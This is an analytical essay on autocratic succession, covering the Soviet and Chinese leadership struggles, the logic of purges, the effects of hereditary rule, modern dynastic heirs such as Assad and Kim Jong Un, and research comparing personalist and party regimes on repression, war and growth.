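When Stalin was dying in March 1953, his lieutenants divided his powers. Georgy Malenkov became premier and seemed to be the new leader. Lavrentiy Beria took over the interior ministry, which now included the political police. Nikita Khrushchev ran the party's central staff and, according to Torigian, hardly anyone thought he could beat the others.

Beria, who had run Stalin's police during some of their worst crimes, behaved like a liberal after Stalin's death. Within weeks he had banned torture, reopened cases the police had fabricated, and freed Molotov's wife, whom Stalin had imprisoned. He telephoned Khrushchev constantly and suggested that the state build country houses for the leadership. Beria would have done well if his colleagues had chosen the man who offered them most, but his popularity alarmed them because he also controlled the police and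 an archive of compromising material about their part in the terror.

Beria's colleagues moved against him on 26 June 1953, at a meeting of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called. When Malenkov pressed a hidden button, army officers waiting in the next room came in and arrested Beria. Several of those present seem not to have expected this, and by Khrushchev's account there was no formal vote. Malenkov's draft speech had proposed only moving Beria to the oil industry. Party rules entitled Beria to defend himself before the Central Committee, but his colleagues never let him speak there. They replaced the chief prosecutor and set up a court of eight judges, only two of whom had any connection with the justice system. Another was Kirill Moskalenko, the general who had arrested Beria. The court had Beria shot in December.

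Malenkov tried to lead by agreement. He let people speak, complained when Pravda gave his own speeches too much space, and promised more food and consumer goods. His colleagues accused him of seeking cheap popularity, and Khrushchev got him removed as premier in 1955. Khrushchev then bullied the rest of the Presidium until seven of its eleven full members tried to remove him in June 1957.

Khrushchev had lost under the Presidium's rules, but he and the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could decide the matter. Zhukov used military aircraft to fly its members to Moscow. When they met, he read out evidence that Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich had approved the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin. Kaganovich asked Khrushchev whether he had also signed death warrants, in Ukraine. The question was fair, but Khrushchev controlled the police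 files, and a former police officer later said the head of the KGB had destroyed those that incriminated him. Khrushchev kept his post. Four months later he dismissed Zhukov, whose help had shown how dangerous he could be.

### What wins a fight at the top?

Torigian finds that personal prestige and compromising material mattered more than policy in these two contests and in two more in China after Mao's death. The rivals disagreed less about policy than they later claimed, and the winners exaggerated the differences to discredit the losers. The winner also had to get the right body to make the decision, and to have the security forces on his side. Torigian therefore finds little support for the common view that leaders win by offering colleagues the best policies or rewards, that a known group of people makes the choice, and that soldiers and police carry it out.

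The rules still had some influence. Torigian calls these struggles a "knife fight with weird rules", in which the winners broke as many rules as they had to but took care to make the result look legal. The losers generally accepted the result rather than split the party.

The more accommodating man lost in both the Soviet Union and China. Malenkov consulted his colleagues more than Khrushchev did, and Hua Guofeng was readier to share power than Deng Xiaoping. Hua could have accused his critics of forming a faction, as Stalin had done to his own critics, but he chose not to. When he realized that Deng was trying to remove him, he decided not to put the party through another fight, which was good for the party but ended his career.

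Four contests are a small sample, and all of them followed the death of a tyrant who left behind many incriminating files. Compromising material may matter less where fewer people have something to hide. The argument about prestige is also flexible. Molotov had far more prestige than Khrushchev and still lost, which Torigian explains by Zhukov's fame as a general and by the files. With three or four factors to choose from, one could explain most outcomes afterwards. But the evidence against the policy explanation is strong, and no one won any of the four contests while the army or the police actively opposed him.

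The most feared contender did not always win either. Beria had the worst reputation, which united the others against him. These struggles seem to have favoured people who would strike first and bend the rules but did not look like the greatest threat until it was too late to stop them.

### When do rulers purge, and whom?

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge their rivals when those rivals are weak rather than when they are most dangerous, because people who expect to be dismissed may stage a coup while they still can. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and within hours Musharraf's supporters had overthrown Sharif.

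A purge is safest when the elite is weak now but likely to recover. Suppose a coup would have a 20 per cent chance of success today and 40 per cent next year, when the officers have had time to regroup. In Sudduth's model, the ruler can purge just enough people to keep next year's chance at 20 per cent. The officers can see this, but they gain nothing by rebelling at once. If he purged more, they would do better to rebel immediately.

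A ruler who has just taken power in a coup is often in this position, because few people are ready to attempt another so soon. Sudduth tested the theory on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to date the removal or demotion of military officers. As it predicted, leaders were more likely to purge when the risk of a coup was low, particularly soon after taking power by coup. But newspapers in a dictatorship miss some dismissals, and scholars don't agree on what counts as a purge. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* explains that some count only cases in which the victim goes to prison or dies, while others include demotions. Sudduth's later and larger dataset, Military Purges in Dictatorships, contains 1,007 purges under 566 leaders, or fewer than two per leader.

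Saddam Hussein purged Iraq's ruling party within days of becoming president in July 1979. He had already been the country's most powerful man for several years, and had just pressured his predecessor into resigning. He called the party's leading members to a hall in Baghdad and had the meeting filmed. A colleague confessed to a plot, someone read out a list of names, and guards led more than sixty men from the room one at a time while the rest began shouting their loyalty. A special court sentenced 22 people to death, and Saddam had other party members serve in the firing squads. Anyone who wanted a career under him now had to be willing to shoot a colleague, and those who did shared his guilt.

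Rulers often turn on the people who came to power with them. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, studied members of the elite in 16 autocracies between 1922 and 2020. They found that dictators were more likely to purge the first generation, who had standing of their own and useful connections throughout the regime. Dictators tended to imprison these people, since killing them might provoke their friends, and leaving them free would let them keep plotting. (Xi Jinping long did the opposite, discarding his recent appointees and sparing his oldest associates.)

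Other research followed 289 senior figures after coups that had replaced a whole regime. The new dictators tended to purge people who had helped them seize power, and to keep those who commanded armed men and could defend the regime against outsiders. People who had helped overthrow one ruler had shown that they might overthrow another. Purging them therefore removes some of the boldest and most ruthless possible successors.

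Leaders who win power by force tend to keep it, at least for a while. Sudduth and Bell (2018) estimate in *The Rise Predicts the Fall* that leaders who forcibly replaced a whole regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than leaders who emerged from an irregular reshuffle among insiders. They argue that a victorious rebel or coup leader has proved how strong his supporters are, so rivals hesitate to challenge him, though this advantage fades as old alliances break up. Even if violent men win power only occasionally, they may rule for a larger share of the time than their numbers suggest.

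### What does a killing say about the killer?

How much we can infer about a leader's cruelty from the killings that brought him to power depends on what would have happened to him if he had shown mercy.

Suppose one contender in ten is cruel, and cruel men always kill a defeated rival. Where sparing a rival may mean dying at his hands, perhaps 80 per cent of other men would also kill, so a winner who kills has only about a 12 per cent chance of being cruel. Where everyone expects mercy, perhaps 5 per cent of other men would kill, and the chance that a killer is cruel rises to about 69 per cent. Mehmed III's killing of his brothers is therefore weaker evidence about his character than the same act would have been in Venezuela, and a man who killed only out of fear might stop once he was safe.

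Even in the violent country, the contest removes the ordinary men who would not kill, which raises the share of cruel men from 10 to 12 per cent. Most leaders have to get through more than one struggle. If each of five rounds eliminated a fifth of the remaining ordinary men and none of the cruel ones, a quarter of those left would be cruel. The real effect could be smaller, because some cruel men lose by being reckless or by frightening their colleagues into uniting against them, as Beria did.

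On Sudduth's argument, even a cold and far-sighted ruler would attack his rivals while they were weak, so killing by a ruler who is already secure is weaker evidence of cruelty than it seems. Stalin's murder of Bukharin, for example, does not by itself show that he enjoyed killing.

The harm a ruler does to people who could never threaten him is more revealing. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people. Most were peasants, workers, priests and members of ethnic minorities, whom regional police arrested to fill quotas set in Moscow. Some historians think Stalin feared that such people would help an invader in the coming war. But the quotas were bound to kill huge numbers of innocent people, and local officials could ask for higher ones. Whether or not Stalin enjoyed this, he gave the victims' lives almost no weight.

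Good deeds during a struggle call for the same scepticism. Beria's ban on torture did good, but he had used torture for years and wanted popularity when he banned it. During the crisis of 1957, Zhukov offered to arrest Khrushchev's opponents. Khrushchev declined, and after his victory he made Molotov ambassador to Mongolia and sent Malenkov to manage a power station in Kazakhstan. Khrushchev may have been more merciful than Stalin, or he may have hoped for similar treatment when he lost power himself. His release of Stalin's prisoners is better evidence that he cared about other people, because most of the prisoners could do nothing for him.

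### Who is left after a purge?

A long terror removes people who object to the killing from the group that will produce the next leader, along with many others who are simply prominent or unlucky. Those who remain have usually learned to hide what they think. When Iona Yakir, a senior army commander, wrote to Stalin in 1937 to beg for his life, Stalin wrote an insult on the letter and passed it to his colleagues. Molotov added that the description was completely accurate, and Kaganovich called for death. Neither Stalin nor anyone else could be sure whether Kaganovich meant it or was writing for Stalin to read.

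By 1953 every serious candidate to succeed Stalin had helped to carry out his terror, since a man who refused would not have remained a candidate. Yet these same men ended the mass killing within months of his death. They had feared it too, and in October 1952 Stalin had denounced Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan so fiercely before the Central Committee that both had reason to expect arrest. The survivors of a purge may have few scruples about harming others and still be keen to make politics safer for themselves. Ordinary Soviet people also benefited, but their safety depended on what their leaders feared, and different fears could have led to more killing.

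Purges may also favour cautious men, who can make dull but less murderous rulers. Leonid Brezhnev joined the party's leadership under Stalin and learned to avoid open conflict. After he replaced Khrushchev in 1964, he removed his rivals one by one, demoting or retiring them. No leader of the party had been executed since Beria, but politicians of Brezhnev's generation did not quite trust the change. According to Torigian, when Brezhnev heard that Khrushchev might have found out about the plot against him, he burst into tears and said that Khrushchev would shoot them all. Khrushchev did very little about the rumours, and the plotters retired him on a pension.

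## What kind of ruler does hereditary succession produce?

A son who inherits power does not have to defeat anyone for it. He may never have betrayed an ally or ordered an arrest, so there is some reason to hope he will be gentler than a man who won a succession struggle. He has also never had to prove that he can run anything. How much he differs from his father depends partly on his genes, his upbringing, who chose him, and what kind of regime he takes over.

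### Why would the elite accept a son?

Many of a dead ruler's generals and ministers would like his job, but they have a lot to lose by fighting for it. Suppose six ministers each hold a post worth 1, the top job is worth 4, and the losers of a fight lose everything. If their chances are equal, fighting is worth 4/6 to each, so all six would do better to keep their posts under someone else. But they have to agree on a successor, and if they choose one of themselves, he can dismiss the other five.

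The ruler's son is an obvious candidate, so people can settle on him without negotiating. Tullock argued that inheritance therefore suits people outside the family as well as the ruler, because it settles the succession without a fight. Kokkonen and Sundell add that a young heir can expect a long reign, so he can promise the elite more years of rewards. A ruler's brothers are usually closer to him in age and can't wait as long for power. Rafael Trujillo kept sending his brother abroad after the brother plotted against him in the 1930s, and Hafez al-Assad survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in the 1980s.

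If Tullock is right, sons should succeed mainly where the elite has no other accepted way of choosing a leader. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* tests this on 258 non-monarchic rulers who each held power for at least three years after the Second World War. A son had a real opportunity to succeed in only 22 cases. In seven of them, the ruler had come to power before his party existed. Five of those seven groomed their sons, and all five sons took office. In the other 15, the party existed before the ruler took power, and only three rulers managed to install a son.

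The simple rule that sons succeed unless the party came before the ruler is therefore right in 17 of 22 cases. The pattern fits Tullock's argument, but 22 cases are not many, and the ruler's personal power could also explain it. A ruler who creates his own party usually has more control over it than one who rose through its ranks, so some of these sons may have succeeded because no one dared to object, rather than because the elite saw any advantage in it.

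### What does a son inherit?

The founder of a dynasty has usually won a coup, a war or a party struggle, so he is probably more able and more ruthless than most people. His son has not been selected this way, which makes him closer to a random draw from the population. But the son may still resemble his father, because he shares half his father's genes and grew up in his house.

Psychologists estimate how far genes explain differences between people by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, or adopted children with their biological parents. In 2002 Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman pooled 51 such studies of antisocial behaviour. They attributed about 41 per cent of the variation to genes and 16 per cent to the environment that siblings share. In a small twin study in 2008, Philip Vernon and colleagues estimated the heritability of Machiavellianism at 31 per cent and of psychopathy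 at 64 per cent. None of these samples consisted of dictators' families, but 30 to 60 per cent is a reasonable range for heritability.

Suppose callousness follows a bell curve and the founder is two standard deviations above average, a level that about 2.3 per cent of people exceed. If the mother is average, the son's expected score is half the heritability multiplied by his father's score. At a heritability of 0.4, that is 0.5 × 0.4 × 2, or 0.4 standard deviations above average. Statisticians call this shift towards the average regression to the mean. Sons vary widely around the expected score, so some will still be as callous as their fathers.

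| Next ruler | Expected score (standard deviations above average) | Chance of scoring above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random person | 0 | 2% |
| Son, if heritability is 0.3 | 0.3 | 4% |
| Son, if heritability is 0.6 | 0.6 | 7% |
| Son, if heritability is 0.4 and upbringing doubles his resemblance to his father | 0.8 | 10% |

Even in the last row, nine sons out of ten are less callous than the founder. If the founder killed people mainly because of his situation, his sons had less callousness to inherit. The same arithmetic applies to good qualities, so the son of an exceptionally able ruler will usually be less able than his father, and a benign founder cannot count on having a benign son.

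A father who chooses among his sons adds another round of selection. On Rhee and Waldman's figures, the most callous of three brothers would typically score about 0.7 standard deviations above the expected score for a son of that family. That is more than the 0.4 a son inherits in the example, so a father who picked his most callous son could undo much of the regression to the mean. Kim Jong Il of North Korea seems to have done something like this. His former sushi chef, Kenji Fujimoto, said Kim thought his second son, Kim Jong Chul, was too soft to rule and preferred the youngest, Kim Jong Un.

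Saddam Hussein's eldest son, Uday, killed one of his father's servants at a party in 1988 and tortured athletes who lost matches. Saddam came to prefer his younger son, Qusay, a quieter man who helped run the security services. Saddam seems to have minded Uday's recklessness more than his cruelty. If the eldest son always inherits, fathers can't choose their heirs, so this rule should produce rulers with the most ordinary characters.

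### Europe's hereditary monarchs

Medieval elites had a good reason to avoid primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits the crown. They wanted a king who could lead an army, and the eldest son might be a child or a fool. In many kingdoms the nobles elected the king, usually from the royal family. In others the crown passed to the ruler's brother. Kokkonen and Sundell compared how 961 monarchs in 42 European states fared under these rules between 1000 and 1800.

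| Who succeeds | Monarchs deposed or killed by domestic enemies | Average reign | Average age on taking the throne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 16% | 21.6 years | 26 |
| Elected candidate | 49% | 12.4 years | 30 |
| Brother | 57% | 9.1 years | 35 |

Kings might have adopted primogeniture once they were already secure. To help account for this possibility, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared the same states before and after they changed their succession rules. The risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election, although only 12 states had changed. For the first two or three centuries after a state adopted primogeniture, however, foreign enemies were more likely to depose its king, perhaps because some heirs were inexperienced or inept.

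A secure king has less reason to buy off his nobles or to kill his relatives, as Ottoman sultans did. But security also protects bad kings, and their subjects may have to put up with them for decades.

In *History's Masters*, the economists Ottinger and Voigtländer studied how much a king's ability mattered. They started with the grades that the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods gave European monarchs' intellects in 1913. Of 339 reigns in 13 states, Woods rated 123 rulers clearly capable, 128 clearly incapable and the rest in between. Ability looks random across these rulers, though the split depends on where Woods chose to draw the lines.

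A historian who knows that a reign went well may be inclined to call the king clever. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding, which affected a king's ability but had nothing to do with how his kingdom was doing. Royal cousins had married each other for generations without knowing that this could damage their children's minds. Much of the inbreeding came from distant branches of the family tree, so even parents who were not close relatives could have a badly inbred child.

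Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who took the throne in 1759, was much less inbred. Woods thought him efficient and just, and Spain prospered. Across the whole sample, a ruler one standard deviation more able increased his state's territory by about 16 per cent and its urban population by about 14 per cent. Able rulers fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles.

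A monarch's ability made no detectable difference to the state's performance where a parliament or some other body substantially limited his power. In England, for example, the link between the two disappeared after 1600. A monarch's character probably also mattered less once others could stop him, but Ottinger and Voigtländer did not test this. A clever king who avoids a risky war is not necessarily kind, and Woods tried to keep moral qualities out of his ratings of intellect.

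### Does wanting a dynasty make rulers behave better?

A ruler who hopes to pass power to his son has a reason to care about the country's future. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, model this as a bargain. The ruler can adopt a policy that benefits the country but costs him something, and the elite cannot force him to. They can, however, agree to accept his child as the next ruler if he does it. He will keep his side of the bargain if

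(1 − p) × B > c

Here B is how much the ruler values his child's succession, c is how much he loses by adopting the good policy, and p is the chance that the elite would accept the child anyway because he or she is popular. Suppose B is 10 and c is 4. If the child has an even chance of being popular, the ruler will adopt the policy, because it adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to his expected benefit. If the child is 80 per cent likely to be popular, he won't, because it adds only 0.2 × 10 = 2.

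Besley and Reynal-Querol tested the idea on leaders who held power between 1874 and 2004, including monarchs. They counted a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country, which was true of 6.4 per cent of the leaders. Where institutions placed only weak limits on the leader, the economy grew about one percentage point a year faster under hereditary leaders than under others. There was no such difference where the limits were strong. Hereditary rule was also more likely to end after several years of poor growth, as one would expect if the elite were enforcing a bargain.

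These heirs were hardly better qualified than other leaders. They took office at 42 on average, compared with 53 for the rest, and were less likely to have a degree. They stayed in office for 11.5 years, compared with 5 for other leaders. If hereditary rule did raise growth, it probably did so by changing leaders' incentives rather than by selecting better people. Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against treating their result as causal. A ruler whose country is doing well may find it easier to hand power to his son.

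The bargain also covers only what the elite want. They may insist on roads and secure property while caring little about prisoners.

### Modern heirs

A dictator's son is not necessarily milder than his father, though foreigners often expect him to be, especially if he has studied in the West. Bashar al-Assad encouraged such hopes when he became president of Syria in 2000. He released hundreds of political prisoners and for a few months allowed people to meet in private homes to discuss reform. But by the end of 2001 the police had arrested the best-known participants. In 2011 his forces fired on protesters, and the civil war that followed killed more than half a million people. Rebels drove him from the country in December 2024.

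His father's security chiefs disliked the political opening of 2000, and Bashar al-Assad may have been too weak to overrule them. Weakness is a much less convincing excuse for the crackdown of 2011, because he had replaced most of them by then. He and many of his officers belonged to the Alawite minority and could expect revenge if they lost, which helps explain why they fought. It does not explain the hangings in Saydnaya prison, where Amnesty International estimated that the authorities killed between 5,000 and 13,000 detainees this way from 2011 to 2015. Those prisoners could no longer threaten him. Whatever he was like as a young eye doctor, he ended up giving their lives almost no weight.

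North Korea's two heirs faced more competition than most heirs do. Kim Jong Il had to outdo an uncle and a half-brother to become his father's choice in the 1970s, partly by promoting his father's personality cult. He then spent two decades gaining control of the party and the army before his father died in 1994, so he was far from a randomly chosen ruler. A famine in the following years killed at least several hundred thousand people. He had inherited a failing economy and the country had lost Soviet aid, but a United Nations inquiry concluded in 2014 that the state had used food to control the population.

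His own son, Kim Jong Un, had gone to school in Switzerland and was still in his twenties when he took over in December 2011. In his first public speech he promised that North Koreans would not have to tighten their belts again, and he gave farms and factories somewhat more freedom. Two years after taking over, he had his powerful uncle, Jang Song Thaek, executed. In 2017 assassins killed his half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, with a nerve agent at a Malaysian airport. Both men could have replaced him, so fear may explain these killings. Fear explains less well why people are executed for distributing foreign television dramas, as the UN human rights office reported in 2025.

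Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan had handled foreign business for the state oil company, and some Western diplomats hoped he would modernize the country after he succeeded his father in 2003. Instead he abolished presidential term limits in 2009, made his wife vice president in 2017, and jailed journalists and opponents. He has killed far fewer of his own people than Assad or the Kims. No one obviously forced him to be harsh, though oil revenue rose steeply after a pipeline to Turkey opened in 2006, which made him less dependent on public support.

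Hun Manet, a graduate of the American military academy at West Point, became prime minister of Cambodia in 2023. His father, Hun Sen, had risen through the ruling party, which made a hereditary succession unlikely by the pattern in Brownlee's data. Hun Sen stayed on as head of the party and said he would take the job back if his son failed. Early hopes of a softer government have mostly been disappointed. In 2024, for example, a court sentenced ten young environmental activists to between six and eight years in prison. This is weak evidence about Hun Manet himself, because his father can still overrule him.

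The best counterexample is Chiang Ching-kuo of Taiwan. He ran the secret police for his father, Chiang Kai-shek, during years when the police imprisoned and executed thousands of suspected opponents. But as president he tolerated a new opposition party in 1986 and ended 38 years of martial law in 1987. He also announced that no one in his family would succeed him. The United States had withdrawn recognition from his government in 1979, which made American goodwill more valuable. Opposition was also growing at home, though he could still have chosen to crush it.

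These half a dozen cases are too few to measure anything, and outsiders remember the heirs who disappointed them. But they suggest that foreign schooling and good manners are poor predictors of how an heir will rule. Sons may usually be less callous than their fathers, but that is hard to see in what Bashar al-Assad or Kim Jong Un did in power. One reason may be that an heir takes over a working security service, and ending its abuses would mean confronting the men who protect him. Even if he is not unusually cruel, the torture will continue if he prefers not to interfere.

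### Iran in 2026

Iran's revolution overthrew a hereditary monarchy in 1979, but in March 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father, Ali Khamenei, as supreme leader. American and Israeli airstrikes had killed his father at the start of the war. Iran had an accepted alternative to inheritance, since its constitution has an assembly of clerics choose the supreme leader, and the assembly had done so once before, in 1989. Tullock's argument may explain why Iran chose the son anyway, because a long contest would have been dangerous for a regime under bombardment.

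The new leader was not well known. *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP profile on Space War, notes that he had never held a government post, though observers believed he was second-in-command in his father's office. His written messages repeated his father's confrontational line. The strikes had left him badly wounded. In August, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* that Iranians had still not seen or heard him.

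Some outsiders still hoped for moderation. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), Donald Trump called the country's new leaders "very rational" and "not radicalized". The same article describes a group of soldiers, clerics and civilians making decisions, rather than one man, so Trump may not have had Mojtaba Khamenei in mind. Azizi (2026), however, argues in *Tehran Games* that by December Mojtaba was consolidating his position and that hardliners close to him, such as Mohsen Rezaei, were rising.

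The war gives any Iranian leader strong reasons to be harsh and suspicious, and Khamenei lost his father to it. His conduct so far is therefore weak evidence of how he would behave in safety, and the decisions may not be his own. Kommersant's *Власти Ирана объяснили, почему Хаменеи не появляется на публике* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a forum in Doha that Khamenei was staying out of sight for security reasons but had full control. Araghchi admitted that he had not yet met him in person.

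## Do personalist rulers behave worse than party leaders?

Political scientists have compared autocrats' records on repression, war, nuclear weapons and economic growth, and personalist rulers do worse on all four than leaders whose party can check them. Comparing many rulers averages out some of the circumstances, such as a war or a domineering father, that can explain much of what a single ruler does. But party regimes carried out several of the largest mass killings of the twentieth century, and most of the comparisons give those killings little or no weight. It is also unclear whether personalist rulers are worse people than other autocrats or behave worse because no one can stop them.

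### Repression, war and nuclear weapons

*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues) measures how much personal power each leader had instead of sorting regimes into types. It finds that dictatorships become more repressive, and respect human rights less, as the leader gathers power. The finding is partly built into this kind of measure, because one of the eight indicators in the standard index of personalism is whether the leader imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial, which is itself repression. But officers are only a small share of the people such regimes abuse, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result.

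Party regimes also repress people in their own ways. Researchers who studied different kinds of repression found that communist regimes restrict speech, travel and association more than other autocracies do, but do not stand out for torture and killing. Someone who cares mostly about free speech could therefore rank autocracies differently from someone who cares mostly about torture.

Peceny and Butler (2004) report in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* that single-party regimes tend to be somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies, and personalist dictatorships more prone to conflict. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks tried to explain such differences by studying which states were first to threaten or use force against another between 1946 and 1999. She grouped autocracies by whether elites could punish the leader and whether the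 regime was civilian or military. Civilian regimes whose elites could punish the leader were no more likely than democracies to start a conflict, but personalist regimes and military juntas were.

Weeks gives two reasons to expect personalist rulers to behave badly. No one around them can punish them for a foolish war, and the way they reach power favours people who are comfortable using force. The second reason is a selection effect. Both usually apply to the same ruler, so we cannot tell from the data how much each contributes.

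Some of the difference may also come from the threats these regimes face. Army officers tend to take power in countries whose territory is already threatened, and in one analysis military regimes were no more likely than others to start conflicts once the researcher accounted for those threats. Similar threats might help explain the record of personalist rulers too.

Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that nuclear weapons are especially attractive to a personalist ruler. A strong army might overthrow him, but a bomb built by scientists can deter invaders without giving any general more troops. He can also spend as much as he likes on it, as North Korea showed when it kept funding its programme during the famine of the 1990s.

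In a 2012 draft, Way and Weeks compared regimes from 1946 to 2009 and found that personalist regimes were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. On one list of nuclear programmes, personalist regimes were pursuing the weapons in 5.4 per cent of their years, compared with 2.7 per cent for all other regimes, including democracies. On a second list, the figures were 7 and 2.1 per cent. After they adjusted for military resources, income and the number of neighbouring states, the odds that a personalist regime was pursuing the weapons in a given year were about five or six times as high as for other regimes.

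Part of this gap comes from slow programmes, because every year of a programme counts. Libya's lasted from 1970 to 2003 without producing a bomb. When Way and Weeks counted only the start of each programme, they found that personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as others to start one in a given year. This estimate is rough because few countries have ever started a programme.

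Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, she notes that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. A ruler who has weakened his ministries and filled them with loyal but mediocre officials can give a dangerous order that no one is able to carry out.

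### The economic record

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares economic growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Growth averaged 1.37 per cent a year in personalist autocracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies with working institutions, and 2.4 per cent in democracies. A country that grows one percentage point faster for fifty years ends up about 64 per cent richer than it would have been. Growth varied far more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies, so many personalist regimes grew fast and many party regimes stagnated.

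Countries often change regime during an economic crisis, which could make the new regime look responsible for the old one's problems. Blattman and colleagues therefore adjusted for each country's lasting characteristics and its income over the previous four years. They repeated the analysis with eight ways of identifying autocracies and six measures of personalism. Where autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the gap was concentrated in personalist regimes. But according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, whether personalist regimes grow more slowly at all depends on the measure of personalism.

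Carl Henrik Knutsen's *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* covers more than 180 states, with data going back to 1789. Knutsen also finds that economies grow faster under single-party regimes than under personalist regimes or monarchies.

Blattman and colleagues trace the penalty to some mixture of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. Investors have reason to hold back if one man can seize their factories, and a ruler who depends on a few cronies can buy their support more cheaply than he can build schools. A ruler might do both without being unusually selfish. The data end in 2010, before Xi Jinping came to power and Vladimir Putin annexed Crimea or invaded Ukraine.

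### The mass killings under party regimes

Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and Khmer Rouge Cambodia each had a ruling party that controlled access to office, and millions of people died under their rule. Between five and eight million died in the Soviet famine of the early 1930s, after the state forced peasants onto collective farms and took their grain. Stalin's police then shot hundreds of thousands more. Tens of millions starved in Mao's Great Leap Forward. From 1975 to 1979, the communist Khmer Rouge executed, starved or worked to death between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly eight million people.

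Most of the regime comparisons start in 1946 or later, so they leave out Stalin's famine and terror. They also leave out Nazi Germany, which had a ruling party, though Hitler controlled it completely. Mao's famine and the Khmer Rouge fall within the period, but each covers only a few years of one country's record, and China, with more than 600 million people, counts the same as a country of one million.

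A few extreme rulers may be a greater danger than the average ruler. Suppose 20 out of 100 personalist rulers each kill 10,000 people, while 2 out of 100 party leaders each kill 5 million. Party leaders would be a tenth as likely to be mass killers, but they would have killed fifty times as many people.

The totals also depend on how researchers classify Stalin and Mao. Geddes, Wright and Frantz give each regime one type for its whole duration, and in their data the Soviet Union, communist China and Khmer Rouge Cambodia are all party regimes. Way and Weeks instead classify each leader by personal power, and count Stalin and Mao as personalists, but not Nikita Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin. The same deaths can therefore count as deaths under party rule in one dataset and under personalist rule in the other.

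The older research on war that Butler and Peceny cite used the first approach, so it counted Stalin's and Mao's conflicts against single-party regimes. Those regimes still came out as somewhat more peaceful. For mass killing, though, reclassifying Stalin and Mao as personalist rulers would change the comparison almost completely.

It is only partly fair to reclassify Stalin and Mao as personalist rulers. Both eventually gained the kind of power that defines one, but only some of the killing took place while they had it.

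The Soviet famine came several years before the terror that destroyed what remained of the party elite. Stalin had already beaten his main rivals, but other Politburo members could still argue with him. Some did when the harvests failed, mostly about how much grain to take. Several went to the provinces themselves to make sure local officials collected it.

By its own count, the Chinese Communist Party executed more than 700,000 people in a campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" that began in 1950. Mao suggested killing about one person in every thousand, and local officials sometimes exceeded this. He still listened to his colleagues then, and they helped him run the campaign.

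The Great Leap Forward is closer to a case of a party failing to constrain its leader. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao to criticize the campaign. Mao had him dismissed, the rest of the leadership went along, and more people starved in 1960 than in any other year of the famine. The party could still correct Mao, but it acted far too late, and his colleagues abandoned the worst policies only once the disaster was undeniable.

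Cambodia fits the personalist explanation worst. Before it won the civil war, the Khmer Rouge leadership decided to empty the cities. In April 1975 its soldiers drove about two million people, including hospital patients, out of Phnom Penh within days. They began executing the old government's officers at once. Pol Pot was the most powerful member of a small group that had worked together for years. Most of his purges of the party's regional leaders came later, so personal rule may have added to the killing but did not begin it.

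A party could also do things that most personalist rulers could not, because it had members in the villages who knew which family had hidden grain. Mobutu Sese Seko of Congo stole a lot of money, but his state had too little control over the countryside to take the harvest from every farm. The party's beliefs also gave its members a reason to take the harvest, since someone who thinks he is building a just society can see a starving peasant as a saboteur.

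Some wider evidence suggests that ideology matters. In 2003 the political scientist Barbara Harff compared 126 episodes of civil war, revolution or state collapse between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them the authorities went on to commit genocide or kill their political opponents en masse. Such killings were about two and a half times as likely where the ruling elite had an ideology that singled out some group as an enemy.

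Most ruling parties never do anything like this. Mexico's PRI and Tanzania's ruling party did not, and the Soviet party stopped after Stalin died. The worst killings came from parties that had recently won a revolution and meant to remake society.

Their leaders had also reached the top in an unusual way for a party regime. Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot all joined a small illegal party and came to power through revolution and civil war. Leaders who instead spent thirty years being promoted by cautious superiors, such as Leonid Brezhnev and Hu Jintao, have not killed their own people on anything like that scale, but they have still done harm. A handful of men around Brezhnev decided to invade Afghanistan in 1979, and the war killed perhaps a million Afghans. Under Xi, the Chinese authorities have detained around a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang.

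### How much does one leader matter?

If a country's situation decides most of what happens, who leads it matters little. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether leaders affect growth by studying those who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Such deaths can happen in good times or bad, so if growth changes for years afterwards, the change of leader is probably the reason.

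Jones and Olken studied 57 such deaths since the Second World War and found that growth changed afterwards by more than chance would explain. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect came from autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures, and they found no clear effect in democracies. Similarly, the ability of Europe's kings mattered only where no parliament could limit them.

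The same two economists later compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that narrowly failed, since luck largely decides whether a bullet hits. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an attempt failed.

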